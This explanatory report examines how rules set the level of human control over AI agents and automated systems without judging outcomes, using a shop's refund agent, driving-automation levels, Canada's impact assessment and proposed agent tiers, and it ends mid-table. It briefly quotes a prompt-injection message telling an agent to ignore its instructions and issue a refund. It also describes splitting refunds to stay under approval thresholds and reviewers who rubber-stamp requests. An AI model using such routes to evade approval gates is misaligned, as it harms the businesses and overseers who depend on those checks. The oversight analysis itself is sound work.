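# How automated systems set the level of human control without judging outcomes

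## What it means to set control without judging the outcome

Human oversight of automated systems means that people approve the systems' actions, watch them, or at least learn of them afterwards. People cannot attend to every action, so an organisation that automates a task usually needs a rule for deciding which ones get a person's attention. Many of these rules can be applied without assessing whether the action is good.

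A shop handles refunds with a software agent, a program built on a language model that carries out tasks for its owner. The agent pays refunds below £100 without telling staff. It pays refunds from £100 to £1,000 and reports them to a member of staff. Above £1,000, it prepares the payment and waits for approval. One day the agent confuses two orders and pays £80 to a customer who returned nothing, and nobody at the shop finds out. The next day a customer returns a faulty £5,000 piano. The agent works out the refund correctly, but the payment waits two days for the manager to come back and approve it. The rule worked as designed both times, because it sets the level of human control by the amount alone, which doesn't show whether the shop owes the money.

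Arrangements like this are common. *Set up two-party approvals*, a help page from the payments company Stripe, explains how to require approval only for refunds above a threshold. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists large refunds among the actions that should trigger human oversight until confidence in the agent grows.

### Actions, rules and merits

Here, an action is a step by which a system changes something outside itself, such as paying money, deleting a record or sending a message. The level of control is how much a person takes part in an action, from doing it themselves to never seeing it. The shop uses three levels. An assignment rule gives each action its level. A person may have written the rule, as at the shop, or a program may have learned it from past cases. A merits check assesses whether the action itself is correct, lawful or desirable.

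The agent judged the merits and wrongly concluded that the customer was due £80. OpenAI recommends agents for work such as refund approval because these decisions involve exceptions and context that fixed rules handle badly. So the shop has a system that judges refunds and a separate rule that doesn't use that system's judgement. An assignment rule is outcome-blind when it uses neither a check of the merits nor an estimate of what that check would find. The term describes only the rule, so the rule that sent the £5,000 request to the manager is outcome-blind even if she reviews the order carefully when she opens the request on Thursday.

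The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says that a business that automates refunds should take account of customers' statutory rights, for instance when goods are faulty or a buyer changes their mind, and of its own contract terms, such as an extended returns period. It also says that someone with suitable experience should regularly check that the agent's decisions reflect the nature of the request, the time limits and the amounts due. These checks involve fact, arithmetic and law, and a decision can be right on one and wrong on another.

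Suppose the shop's policy deducts a quarter from every refund as a handling fee. A customer rejects an £80 kettle that failed in its first week, and the agent pays her £60. The refund follows the shop's policy exactly, but it is unlawful, because a buyer who promptly rejects faulty goods has a statutory right to the full price. Another customer returns an £80 jacket with no faults long after the returns period has ended, and the agent pays him in full. That refund breaks the shop's policy, but it is legal, and the owner may be glad the agent made it if the customer spends £2,000 a year there.

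Judging whether an action is "correct" therefore requires a standard, which here is the facts of the order and the shop's own instructions. Whether it is "desirable" depends on whose interests count, and the owner and customer will often disagree. The European Union's guidelines on trustworthy AI make a similar division, which *AI Ethics Guidelines* summarises as lawful, ethical and robust. The similarity is loose because those qualities describe a whole system, while a merits check concerns a single action.

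### In, on and out of the loop

The usual names for levels of human control describe a person's position relative to the "loop" in which a machine takes in information and acts. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) applied them to robotic weapons. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does so while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does so without any human input. In the shop, a person is in the loop above £1,000, on the loop between £100 and £1,000, and out of the loop below £100. The labels fit actions better than systems, because one agent can work at all three levels.

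The middle band fits least well, because being on the loop means being able to intervene, and once a report arrives after the payment, the shop can only try to get the money back. Human Rights Watch faced the same problem with weapons. Its category of "fully autonomous" weapons includes those with a human on the loop whose supervision is so limited that the weapons are effectively out of the loop. By that standard, if nobody at the shop opens the reports, a £500 refund is as unsupervised as an £80 one.

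"In the loop" also covers very different arrangements of people and machines. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies them with tools from the theory of computation, using the example of a route planner. If the planner offers the driver one route to accept or reject, the paper calls this trivial monitoring, because the driver can stop the process but cannot otherwise change the result. If it offers several routes and the driver picks one, the driver's choice is the result. If planner and driver go back and forth over departure times, stops and types of route, the driver shapes the result throughout. A button that approves or denies a refund would be trivial monitoring, which Chiodo and colleagues class as "on the loop". This report follows the more common usage, in which a person is in the loop whenever the action must wait for their approval. The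 disagreement is partly about words, but it draws attention to how little the approver can do, since she can block a £60 refund but cannot raise it to £80. "Trivial" describes only the computation, and Chiodo and colleagues grant that the power to stop a machine can be crucial for safety.

Another term, human in command, came into wide use through the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. *Human Agency and Oversight* defines it as the ability to oversee a system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical impact, and to decide when and how to use the system. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, gives the example of a system that decides employees' pay rises. The person in command makes sure that the results as a whole stay within a defined level of parity, without examining individual decisions.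 The shop's owner is in command when she sets the £100 line, reads the monthly total or switches the agent off, and she can do all of these without looking at individual refunds.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) treat in-command, in-the-loop and on-the-loop oversight as a set of models to apply according to risk. This section treats human in command separately, because the person in command chooses the assignment rule. The expert group gave a reason for having such rules when it defined human in the loop as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle and added that this is often "neither possible nor desirable".

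### Permissions and filters

Two other controls sit close to assignment rules in most software, and people easily confuse them.

Access control determines whether a system may take an action at all. Stripe offers both access control and human approval on one settings screen. An administrator who writes a rule for an action chooses either "Require approval", which pauses the action until a reviewer decides, or "Block", which rejects it outright for as long as the rule stands. Requiring approval still permits the action, but only with a second person's consent.

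A filter examines content and stops what it classifies as bad. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a message that tells an agent to ignore its previous instructions and refund $1,000 to the sender. A classifier marks the message unsafe, and the refund function never runs. The guide treats the threshold for human approval as a separate safeguard. Arcjet's *How to Add Human Review and Approval Gates to AI Agent Actions* distinguishes the two by their possible results. An ordinary check in code returns "allow" or "deny", while a managed policy can also return "Hold", which sends the action to the system's owner. Arcjet sells such policies and has an interest in recommending them, but the distinction holds without the product, because even a better filter cannot give the manager's consent.

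Setting control without judging outcomes has a practical advantage. A cleverly worded message may get past a classifier, which has to interpret language, but it cannot change whether a £5,000 payment exceeds a £1,000 threshold. A thief could still stay under the threshold by asking for eleven refunds of £95. Stripe lets administrators add a condition on the number of requests within a given period, which could catch the series without determining whether the shop owed any of the refunds.

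### Degrees of separation

Assignment rules differ in how much information about an action they use. The simplest rules use only the action's type. By default, Stripe requires approval for every refund made through a credential marked as belonging to an AI agent. Such a rule clearly doesn't judge the outcome, but it is crude because a £3 refund needs the same approval as a £3,000 one.

Other rules depend on the stakes, meaning how much would be lost if the action were wrong. The shop's rule does this with a single number. OpenAI recommends that developers rate each of an agent's tools low, medium or high according to whether it only reads data or also changes it, what account permissions it needs, its financial impact and its reversibility (whether somebody can undo the action, how fast and at what cost). The rating can then trigger an automatic check or an escalation, which passes the action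 to a person before it takes effect. A rating for a whole tool resembles a rule about types of action, because every refund goes through the same refund tool. To treat large refunds differently, the developer has to make the rule also check the amount of each one.

Rules about stakes are outcome-blind too. A £5,000 refund costs more than an £80 refund if it is wrong, but it may be much less likely to be wrong. The word "risk" tends to obscure this distinction because it often covers both the size of a loss and its probability. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), reporting on agent safety after an expert meeting in Singapore, want human decisions calibrated to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Such a rule is outcome-blind if "risk" means severity, but applying it involves some judgement of the merits if "risk" includes the likelihood that this particular action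 is a mistake. They also cite a framework from Singapore's media and technology regulator with four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and boundaries that the user has set. Outlier behaviour differs from the other three because, although an unusual refund need not be wrong, the main reason to single it out is the suspicion that it might be.

Rules that use the system's confidence are the borderline case. Suppose the agent gives each decision to pay or refuse a refund a probability of being right, and the shop sends every decision below 90 per cent to a person. That probability is an estimate of how a merits check would come out, so on the strict definition the rule is not outcome-blind. But nobody has checked the decision, and the estimate inherits the errors of the system that made both. The Competition and Markets Authority gives the example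 of an agent that does not always take the business's extended returns policy into account. Such an agent could refuse a valid claim with 97 per cent confidence, and under this rule no person would review the refusal. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) describes as flawed the assumption that automated systems will hand control to people in atypical situations.

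Some signals treated as confidence do not concern the merits. OpenAI suggests that an agent escalate after several failed attempts to understand what a customer wants. The number of failed attempts measures difficulty in the conversation, so a rule that uses it can stay outcome-blind. Practical guides also conflate confidence with stakes. The introductory page *Human in the loop* shows a diagram in which low confidence sends an action to a person, but its example is an agent that escalates according to the refund amount. A learned rule can estimate the merits from very little information. A model trained to predict which refunds reviewers will reject does so even if the amount is its only input. The shop's fixed threshold makes no prediction about the refund in hand, although the owner may have chosen £100 by comparing past losses with the cost of staff time.

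Rules at the far end inspect the action's content. A program might compare each refund with the order record, the return date and the policy, and escalate any that do not match. This program partly checks whether the refund is correct, so it no longer sets control without judging the outcome. A rule that escalates every message containing the word "solicitor" also depends on content, but it involves no view on whether the customer is right. A rule judges the outcome when it uses the content to assess whether the action is correct, lawful or desirable.

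### What an approval proves

Under an outcome-blind rule, you can infer very little about an action from its level of control. The £80 refund went out without approval because it was below £100, and the £5,000 refund waited because it was above £1,000. Even a request that never receives approval may have met no objection, because requests on Stripe expire after 14 days if nobody has approved them, whether or not the shop owes the refund.

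Approval seems to be stronger evidence because a person has seen the action, but how much stronger depends on what that person did. Stripe stops users from approving their own requests, lets the requester attach a justification, and logs each approval and denial. The reviewer looks at the details and taps a button. The log can show that a second person consented, but the entry is the same whether they compared the details carefully with the order or tapped the button quickly between meetings. The European Union paper calls human involvement "meaningful" only if it improves the quality of decisions rather than being a procedural formality, and warns that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes.

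The distinction may matter little to the customer, because the Competition and Markets Authority holds a business responsible for what its agent does, as it would for an employee, whether or not anyone approved the action. But inside the business, and in settings where responsibility is less settled, people treat an approval as a sign that somebody judged the action and can answer for it. If the rule that required the approval ignored the action's merits, what can people conclude about the action from the approval or its absence?

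## What published scales of human control measure and leave out

Engineers, standards bodies and governments have published scales of human control since the 1970s. A scale defines levels, but using it also requires a rule for assigning them to actions or systems, and only some of the published documents supply one. What people can learn about an action from its level depends on what the scale sorts and what information is used to sort it, though people often quote a level as if it showed how good or safe a system is.

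### Sharing a decision with a computer

The best-known scale began with underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles remotely, especially the manipulators and sensors they use to find and recover objects. Their ten levels describe ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, reproduces the levels from a later summary. From least to most automated, they are:

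1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts alone.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
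10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

The shop's refunds fit this list easily. The £5,000 refund is at level 5, a £500 refund is at level 7, and an £80 refund is at level 8 as long as staff can look it up. An £80 refund stays at level 8 even when the agent confuses two orders, because the list only covers who proposes, who consents and who finds out. The owner made her own rule that large refunds go at level 5 and small ones at level 8, and the list doesn't include a reason for it.

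The list does separate some arrangements that the phrase "on the loop" covers. A person can stop the action before it happens at level 6 but learns of it too late to do so at level 7. At level 6 the action also goes ahead if the person doesn't respond, whereas an unanswered Stripe request expires. An auditor who found no recorded objection to a payment would need to know which default applied before drawing any conclusion from that.

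The ten levels treat a decision as a single task. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides it into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. When a customer asks for £5,000, the shop's agent fetches the order, compares it with the returns policy and works out the amount, and only the payment needs the manager's approval. If she relies on the agent's summary, she controls the last stage but has no independent view of the first three. Level 5 describes her position correctly but omits that the agent supplied everything she knows about the case.

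Parasuraman and colleagues also offered their model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Designers first consider the effects on people, such as mental workload, complacency and loss of skill. The automation's reliability and the possible consequences of its errors are secondary criteria. Reliability partly reflects whether the automation's actions are right, but only as an average. If a tool is given its level of automation because it is right 99 times in 100, the one wrong action has the same level as the 99 right ones.

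Shneiderman objects that one-dimensional levels suggest that more automation must mean less human control. He wants designers to aim for high levels of both, and notes that people who use cameras and home appliances value the automation and still see themselves as in control. He also quotes Sheridan's 2000 remark that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the stage model and argues that simplifying or elaborating it can address some of the doubts that another researcher, Kaber, raised about using it in design.

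Shneiderman is right that the ten levels leave something out. They record only a person's part in a given decision, so they don't show that the shop's owner is in command of refunds as a whole.

### Roles set by design

The usual levels for self-driving cars also describe who does what. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, defines six levels, starting with no driving automation at Level 0. The levels cover the real-time work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching the road, but not the choice of destination. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. A Level 4 system needs no such person, because it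 can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. A Level 5 system can also drive anywhere a typically skilled human driver can.

SAE International describes its levels as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal". *Automated Driving*, SAE's summary of the standard's first edition, contains nearly the same statement. SAE also does not rank the levels by merit, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2.

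The definitions support this, because they set no requirement for how well a system drives. But people understandably treat the levels as a ranking, because SAE International numbered them, describes a "step-wise progression" through them, and lists settling the scope of laws and regulations among their purposes. If a legislature sets a requirement for every Level 3 car, the level has legal consequences whatever the engineers intended.

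The manufacturer sets a car's level, which can't be determined just by watching the car drive. The system's design and the instructions to the user determine the roles. Someone who ignores the road while using Level 1 cruise control is still the driver. At Level 3, a person who has fallen asleep in the driver's seat is still the "fallback-ready user" in the standard's terms. A Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. These conventions give engineers and lawyers a stable vocabulary, but they also mean the level doesn't show whether anyone is paying attention.

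A Level 3 system also hands over control without evaluating individual manoeuvres. It signals the person to take over when it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, or when it detects a relevant failure. If a car misreads a road marking but registers no fault, it might never send that signal.

Feng and colleagues proposed a similar scale for AI agents in 2025. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, adapt it for regulated work and illustrate it with examples from public administration. The scale treats autonomy as the designer's decision about how far an agent operates without its user, separately from how capable the agent is. Each of its five levels takes its name from the user's role:

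- An operator gives commands, and the agent carries out a specific subtask.
- A collaborator works back and forth with the agent, for example by editing its draft of a permit assessment.
- A consultant gives direction when the agent, which leads the planning, pauses to ask for it.
- An approver gives or withholds consent before consequential actions.
- An observer monitors an agent that otherwise works alone, and can intervene.

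The manager who receives the £5,000 request is an approver. The definition of that role depends on the word "consequential", and somebody still has to decide which actions are consequential. The shop does this with its £1,000 threshold.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as independent of agency, which depends on the tools an agent can use. An unsupervised agent with few tools has high autonomy and low agency. Safin and Balta argue that designers in regulated settings must consider autonomy and agency together, because an agent that works with less human correction needs tighter limits on what it can do. They class reversibility under agency because it depends on the action, not on who authorised it, so the manager's approval doesn't make £5,000 any easier to recover.

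Safin and Balta also distinguish two ways of bringing in a person. A checkpoint stops the agent at a fixed step regardless of its confidence or the quality of its output, so it doesn't judge outcomes. With escalation in their narrower sense, the agent itself decides to stop, for instance because its confidence in an answer has fallen below a threshold. A stop triggered by low confidence depends on an estimate of whether the answer is right. Both methods can make a person an approver, so that label doesn't show whether the quality of the output played any part in bringing her in.

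### Canada's score for a whole system

The designer or manufacturer chooses the level on the scales above, whereas Canada's federal government calculates it from a questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies when federal departments use software to make or support decisions that affect people's legal rights, privileges or interests. Departments must first complete the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which places the system at one of four impact levels. Like the risk classes in the European Union's AI Act, these levels apply to a whole system, so a routine approval and a refusal that cuts off someone's income can come from the same Level II system.

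As of May 2026, the assessment has 65 risk questions worth at most 169 points. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points and questions about impact up to 52. The impact questions cover effects on rights, health and economic interests, as well as the duration and reversibility of the decision. The remaining 62 points concern the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. A system's use of data can therefore add slightly more to its score than its effects on people.

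Another 41 questions, worth 77 points, cover mitigation, including consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the available mitigation points, the tool deducts 15 per cent from the risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level.

The table combines these bands with the requirements for human involvement and approval in the directive as amended in 2023. The government has since renumbered parts of the directive, but under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2026 guidance, the extent of human involvement still depends on the level.

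| Impact level | Score | Human involvement in decisions | Approval to operate the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | The system may decide without direct human involvement | None |
| II: moderate impact | 26–50% | The system may decide without direct human involvement | None |
| III: high impact | 51–75% | People must be able to intervene at specific points, and a person makes the final decision | Deputy head of the department |
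| IV: very high impact | 76–100% | People must be able to intervene at specific points, and a person makes the final decision | Treasury Board |

Suppose a system that assesses benefit claims scores 90 of 169 risk points, or 53 per cent. This puts it at Level III, so a person must make the final decision on each claim. If the department also earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over 80 per cent, the deduction reduces the risk score to 76.5 points, or 45 per cent. The system is then at Level II and may refuse claims without direct human involvement. With 61 mitigation points, the department would get no deduction and the system would stay at Level III.

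The deduction is defensible because good data and a working appeals process can reduce harm, but they don't replace an official who decides the claim. An appeal can correct a wrongful refusal after the claimant has gone without money, whereas the official might have prevented the refusal. Under this scoring, a department with enough safeguards of one kind can do without the other. Consultation accounts for only ten of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could qualify for the deduction without earning any of those ten.

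If a department doesn't know the answer to a question, it must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it means that knowing less about a system can lower its risk score. If the department in the example doesn't know the answers behind six of its 90 risk points, its score falls to 84, or 49.7 per cent, and the system drops without any mitigation to Level II, which doesn't require a human decision.

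The timing of the assessment limits this problem. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when they can't yet know some answers, and again before the system goes into use, to confirm that the result reflects what they built. They must also update it on a schedule and when the system's functions or scope change. A department that can answer the remaining questions the second time will get the higher score. But the instruction also applies the second time, so an answer that is still unknown still lowers the level.

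At every level from I to IV, departments must consult their legal services before development starts, test the system, monitor its outcomes and tell people how they can challenge a decision. Under the directive's 2023 text, the testing must cover unintended bias in the data and the model, and the monitoring must cover whether outcomes comply with the law. These duties check the merits of decisions, or at least prepare for such checks. A low level therefore exempts a department from having a person decide each case, but not from finding out whether the decisions are good.

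The questionnaire does take some account of merit, with questions about the system's expected performance against targets and how well it performs for different groups of clients. But the answers describe the system's performance in general, and the level they help to set applies equally to its correct and incorrect decisions.

Software that only sorts cases can also fall under the directive. Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes software that triages applications by complexity when the machine defined the criteria. It excludes triage by legislated rules that need no judgement to apply, such as those based on age or province of residence. A department that trains a model to decide which applications an officer sees has to assess that model, even if it never grants or refuses an application.

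The guide also counts a decision as partly automated when software recommends an outcome and an officer makes the final decision. So at Level III a person must decide, but she may start from the software's recommendation. The rule on final decisions does not specify how closely she must examine the case before accepting that recommendation.

### Five criteria for security work

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes an assignment rule for AI models that write, defend and test software. It applies to kinds of action, so one system can work at several levels. At L0 a person does the work, and at L1 the model advises. At L2 a person approves each action and must form a view before seeing the model's recommendation. At L3 the model acts within limits that somebody set in advance, and a person can stop it. At L4 people learn about the action afterwards or not at all. Five criteria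 determine the highest level an action may have:

- consequence, meaning how severe the harm would be if the action were wrong
- reversibility, which Ghanem considers the most important of the five
- time-criticality, meaning whether the decision has to come faster than a competent person could review it
- verifiability, meaning whether a reliable check exists that is independent of the model taking the action
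- adversarial exposure, meaning whether an attacker could influence the inputs, or whether the action affects the models and safeguards themselves

An action can reach L4 only if it is easily reversible, low in consequence, independently verifiable and little exposed to attackers. Ghanem's example is removing duplicate security alerts. An action that fails one of these conditions can reach L3. So can an urgent action that is either reversible or verifiable, such as blocking a source of traffic for a period that ends automatically. L2 covers actions that are serious or hard to reverse but leave time for review, such as merging generated code that controls who can log in. An action is limited to L1 when it has no good independent check and either its consequences or its exposure to attackers is high. People always decide on changes to the specification, the limits or the safeguards.

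This rule would be stricter than the shop owner's. An £80 refund is hard to recover, and the shop has time to review it, so it belongs at L2 unless the owner classes it as reversible. She would make that choice, because Ghanem leaves the thresholds for "low" and "high" to an accountable owner.

A single case can meet the conditions for two levels. Suppose a model wants to disconnect a hospital server that may be under attack. The action is urgent and easily reversible, which satisfies the conditions for L3. But disconnecting the wrong server could cause serious harm, and the hospital has no independent way to check the model's judgement in time, which satisfies the conditions for L1. Ghanem does not say which level takes precedence, so it is unclear whether the model should act immediately, as at L3, or only give advice, as at L1.

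Verifiability is the criterion that comes closest to judging the merits. It depends on whether a merits check exists, not on what the check found, so a rule that uses it can remain outcome-blind. But in one of Ghanem's L3 examples, a model may deploy a software patch to a small group of machines if the patch has passed fixed tests and can be rolled back automatically. If failing those tests would have kept the patch out of L3, the result of a merits check helped set its level.

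Ghanem also requires evidence that the check is independent. Suppose one model introduces a flaw into 10 per cent of its code, and a second model reviewing that code misses 20 per cent of flaws that somebody else planted. If the two models failed independently, 2 per cent of the code would be flawed and still pass. If the real figure is 6 per cent, the reviewer is missing 60 per cent of the first model's flaws, three times its rate on the planted flaws. Models with similar training may share blind spots, so adding a second model isn't enough to make an action verifiable.

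The rule is still a proposal. Ghanem presents its central claims as hypotheses and sets out how others could refute them. Nobody has directly measured whether models from a common source fail together when used to build, defend and test software, although related studies of separately generated programs and of models judging other models suggest that they do.

### Approvals that have to be real

Almost every level discussed so far can be assigned before the system handles a single case. By contrast, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, working draft, September 2026) proposes five tiers for AI agents in financial firms, one of which depends on how people behave.

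At T0 the agent can only read or suggest, and at T1 it assists with single actions that a person starts. At T2 it carries out a multi-step task, and a person approves every material action after seeing exactly what it will affect. At T3 it handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. At T4 it acts without approval inside limits that software enforces. Another label, U, marks deployments whose limits or fallback nobody has specified.

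A firm can claim T2 only if its approval log has evidence of substantive review, with reviewers taking time over requests and sometimes editing or rejecting them. If reviewers consistently accept whatever appears, Hsu and colleagues classify the deployment as T3, even if the software is configured to require approval. An inattentive bank reviewer therefore changes the tier of the system she is supposed to supervise. This differs from the SAE levels, from which the tiers were partly adapted, where the sleeping Level 3 driver keeps her role because the design gave it to her.

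Reclassifying the agent as T3 may still overstate human control, because a T3 agent is supposed to recognise hazards and hand over to a person. An agent built to wait for approval at every step might not be able to do this. Once its reviewers stop reading its requests, it may act without effective approval or a tested way of asking for help.

Approval logs can also mislead. If an agent makes one mistake in a thousand actions, a careful reviewer will approve almost everything, and her rejection rate will look like that of someone who never reads the requests. Longer review times may only mean that she was away from her desk. Hsu and colleagues suggest a better test, in which testers insert harmless but materially incorrect proposals and intercept them before they take effect. Because the testers know which proposals are wrong, they can measure the share that reviewers catch, regardless of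 how long each review takes.

This test brings merit into the scale indirectly. It measures how often reviewers catch known mistakes, and the result affects the deployment's tier, while each real action still goes to a reviewer whether or not it is correct. A high catch rate makes an approval stronger evidence that the action was right, at least for mistakes similar to those in the test, but it can't establish that any particular approval was correct.

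The strength of a T2 claim also depends on who supplied the evidence. Hsu and colleagues allow a firm to start with a profile based on its own documents and settings, without running any tests. For the next grade of assurance, the firm tests the agent, and for the highest, an independent assessor tests it. A bank's statement that its agent is at T2 could have any of these three grades of assurance.

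The tier doesn't measure risk by itself either. The draft separately records the kinds of action an agent may take, in twelve classes organised by reversibility. Some software gates directly enforce distinctions based on reversibility. Judged by the kind of action alone, an unsupervised agent that only reads data is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. A T4 system with a tested safe state may also be safer than a T3 system whose human fallback is unreliable.

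### The scales compared

A level assigned from design documents shows how people were meant to take part. Ghanem also asks for evidence that reviewers catch errors. The financial-services tiers go further, since a deployment moves to another tier when its approval logs show reflexive acceptance.

| Scale | What it sorts | What determines the level | Where merit comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Ways to share a decision | The designer's choice | Nowhere |
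| Parasuraman and colleagues | Automation at each of four stages | Effects on people, then reliability and the cost of errors | Average reliability |
| SAE International | Driving features | The manufacturer's design and instructions | Nowhere, and the standard rejects any ranking |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role alongside an agent | The designer's choice | Nowhere in the roles themselves |
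| Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat | Whole decision systems | Risk points, less 15 per cent for enough mitigation | Expected performance of the whole system |
| Ghanem | Kinds of security action | Five criteria | Whether an independent check exists, and in one example whether the action passed it |
| Hsu and colleagues | Agents as deployed | Configuration and, for T2, evidence of real review | Whether reviewers catch planted errors |

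## What formal analysis shows about these rules

The shop's owner set her £100 and £1,000 thresholds before she saw any of the refunds they would apply to. Checking each refund to decide whether it needed a person would have used up the attention she was trying to save. Formal analysis compares the effort of making decisions with the harm from wrong ones. It can show which threshold is best under given assumptions, but not whether those assumptions are true.

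### Deciding in advance how to decide

*Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1998 working paper; published in *Ethics* in 1999) examines the strategies people adopt in advance to avoid ordinary decisions or make them easier. Choosing such a strategy is a second-order decision. A dieter makes one by banning dessert, and so does a legislature that leaves pollution policy to an agency. The paper starts from the generalisation that rational people minimise the sum of decision costs and error costs. Decision costs include time, money and anxiety, and errors are outcomes worse than the best available.

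A rule usually takes a lot of thought beforehand and very little once cases arrive, while delegation takes less thought beforehand and leaves the work to somebody else. The shop combines the two by using a rule about amounts to determine whether the owner delegates a refund to the agent or to the manager. So she can go wrong by setting the wrong threshold or by trusting the wrong delegate.

Rules also produce errors that a careful look at each case would avoid, such as the delayed piano refund and the unnoticed £80 mistake. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit consider some of these errors tolerable when an organisation has very many decisions to make. A softer strategy is a presumption, which holds unless somebody shows a good reason against it. The shop could presume that refunds below £100 need no approval, but someone would then have to look out for exceptions, which brings back some of the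 work that the rule saved.

### When a review pays for itself

For a single action, the comparison fits in one line. Let c be the cost of a review, d the catch rate, p the chance that the action is wrong, and s the loss if it is. Without a review, the expected cost is p·s. With one, it is

C = c + (1 − d)·p·s

because the shop pays for the review and still bears the losses from the errors that the reviewer misses. Review is the cheaper option when c + (1 − d)·p·s is less than p·s, which simplifies to

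d·p·s > c

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a review takes £2 of the manager's time, the agent gets one refund in 200 wrong (p = 0.5%), and a wrong refund loses the full amount. If the manager catches 90 per cent of errors, review is worth its cost for refunds above £2 ÷ (0.9 × 0.005), or about £444. If she catches 20 per cent, it is worth its cost only above £2,000. The owner's £1,000 threshold would be right if she caught 40 per cent.

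A reviewer who catches fewer bad refunds should review fewer refunds. At a catch rate of 20 per cent, reviewing a £500 refund costs £2 and saves 50p. An owner who worries about careless approvals would therefore do better to raise the catch rate before lowering the threshold to require more approvals.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent condition for software that reads financial documents. It adds that if human review is expensive enough, or leaves enough errors behind, review isn't worthwhile, however uncertain the software's output is. *READY or Not* (2026), which evaluates AI agents for business use, recalculates its results under different assumptions about how often human review succeeds, without changing the evidence about the agents. The assumed success rate, more than the agents' ability, determined which reliability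 targets could be met.

If a shop guesses d, its answer is therefore mostly a guess. Experiments have measured catch rates in other settings, but the owner needs the rate for her own manager. She could plant known errors, as Hsu and colleagues suggest. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also suggests having people with enough time establish which past cases were wrong, then comparing their findings with what reviewers catch under a normal workload.

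The same reasoning covers refunds that the agent pays first and reports afterwards. Suppose reading a report costs 50p, the reader notices half of the errors, and the shop recovers half of the money in those cases. Reports then save a quarter of the expected loss. They pay for themselves on refunds above £400, but above about £462 it is cheaper to have the manager who catches 90 per cent of errors approve the refund first. The middle band, where reports are the cheapest option, is therefore too narrow to be of much use. If the shop could recover 90 per cent of the money, the band would run from about £222 to £667, because finding an error late is more valuable when more of the money can be recovered, even though the refund is no more likely to be right.

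### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the cost of refusing correct refunds. Suppose the manager refuses one in every 100 correct refunds, and each refusal costs the shop £30 in complaints and lost business. That adds about 30p to the cost of a review and raises the £444 threshold to about £511. In 1,000 refunds, she would stop four or five wrong ones and refuse about ten correct ones. When errors are rare, even a careful reviewer can refuse more correct actions than wrong ones.

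The delay a review causes also varies. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer whose time is the bottleneck, so every minute spent on one AI draft delays the work waiting behind it. As the queue grows, a draft has to look riskier to be worth checking, and more drafts go out unchecked. The shop's threshold stays the same in a busy week, so either refunds wait longer, or the manager spends less time on each and her catch rate probably falls.

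Finally, the formula treats every action separately, although one unnoticed mistake can cause others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this effect to a simple cost model. If errors don't spread, the optimal policy for a class of similar actions is to review all of them or none, because a review is equally worthwhile for each. If errors do spread, reviewing only some of them can be optimal. For an agent whose expected harm per action is about a third of the cost of a review, the optimal share in the model is roughly a fifth. The model is conceptual and its parameters are not estimates. It also assumes that reviewed actions cause no harm, which amounts to a catch rate of 100 per cent.

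Some AI reviewers behave much as the simple arithmetic predicts. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports 540 sessions in which a language model checked drafts by another AI. The instructions counted a full check as 27 minutes and a missed error as ten hours, so checking saved time on average when more than 4.5 per cent of drafts contained an error. In almost every session the model checked everything or nothing, and the switch from nothing to everything came near that error rate. But the experimenters told the model the error rate, whereas a business usually has to find out its own.

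### One treatment for a whole class

If the owner knew p for each refund, she could apply the formula to each. An outcome-blind rule doesn't use each refund's p. She may set the threshold using the average error rate of a class, or she may leave p out and choose a round figure. Either way, every refund in the class gets the same treatment, whether or not the refund is correct.

The cost of this depends on how mixed the class is. Suppose nine refunds in ten are routine, with a 0.1 per cent chance of error, and the tenth follows an exchange of goods, which the agent gets wrong 4.1 per cent of the time. The average is still 0.5 per cent. With the manager who catches 90 per cent of errors, the savings look like this:

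| Refund | Average saving from a review | Routine refund | After an exchange | What a rule based on the average does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
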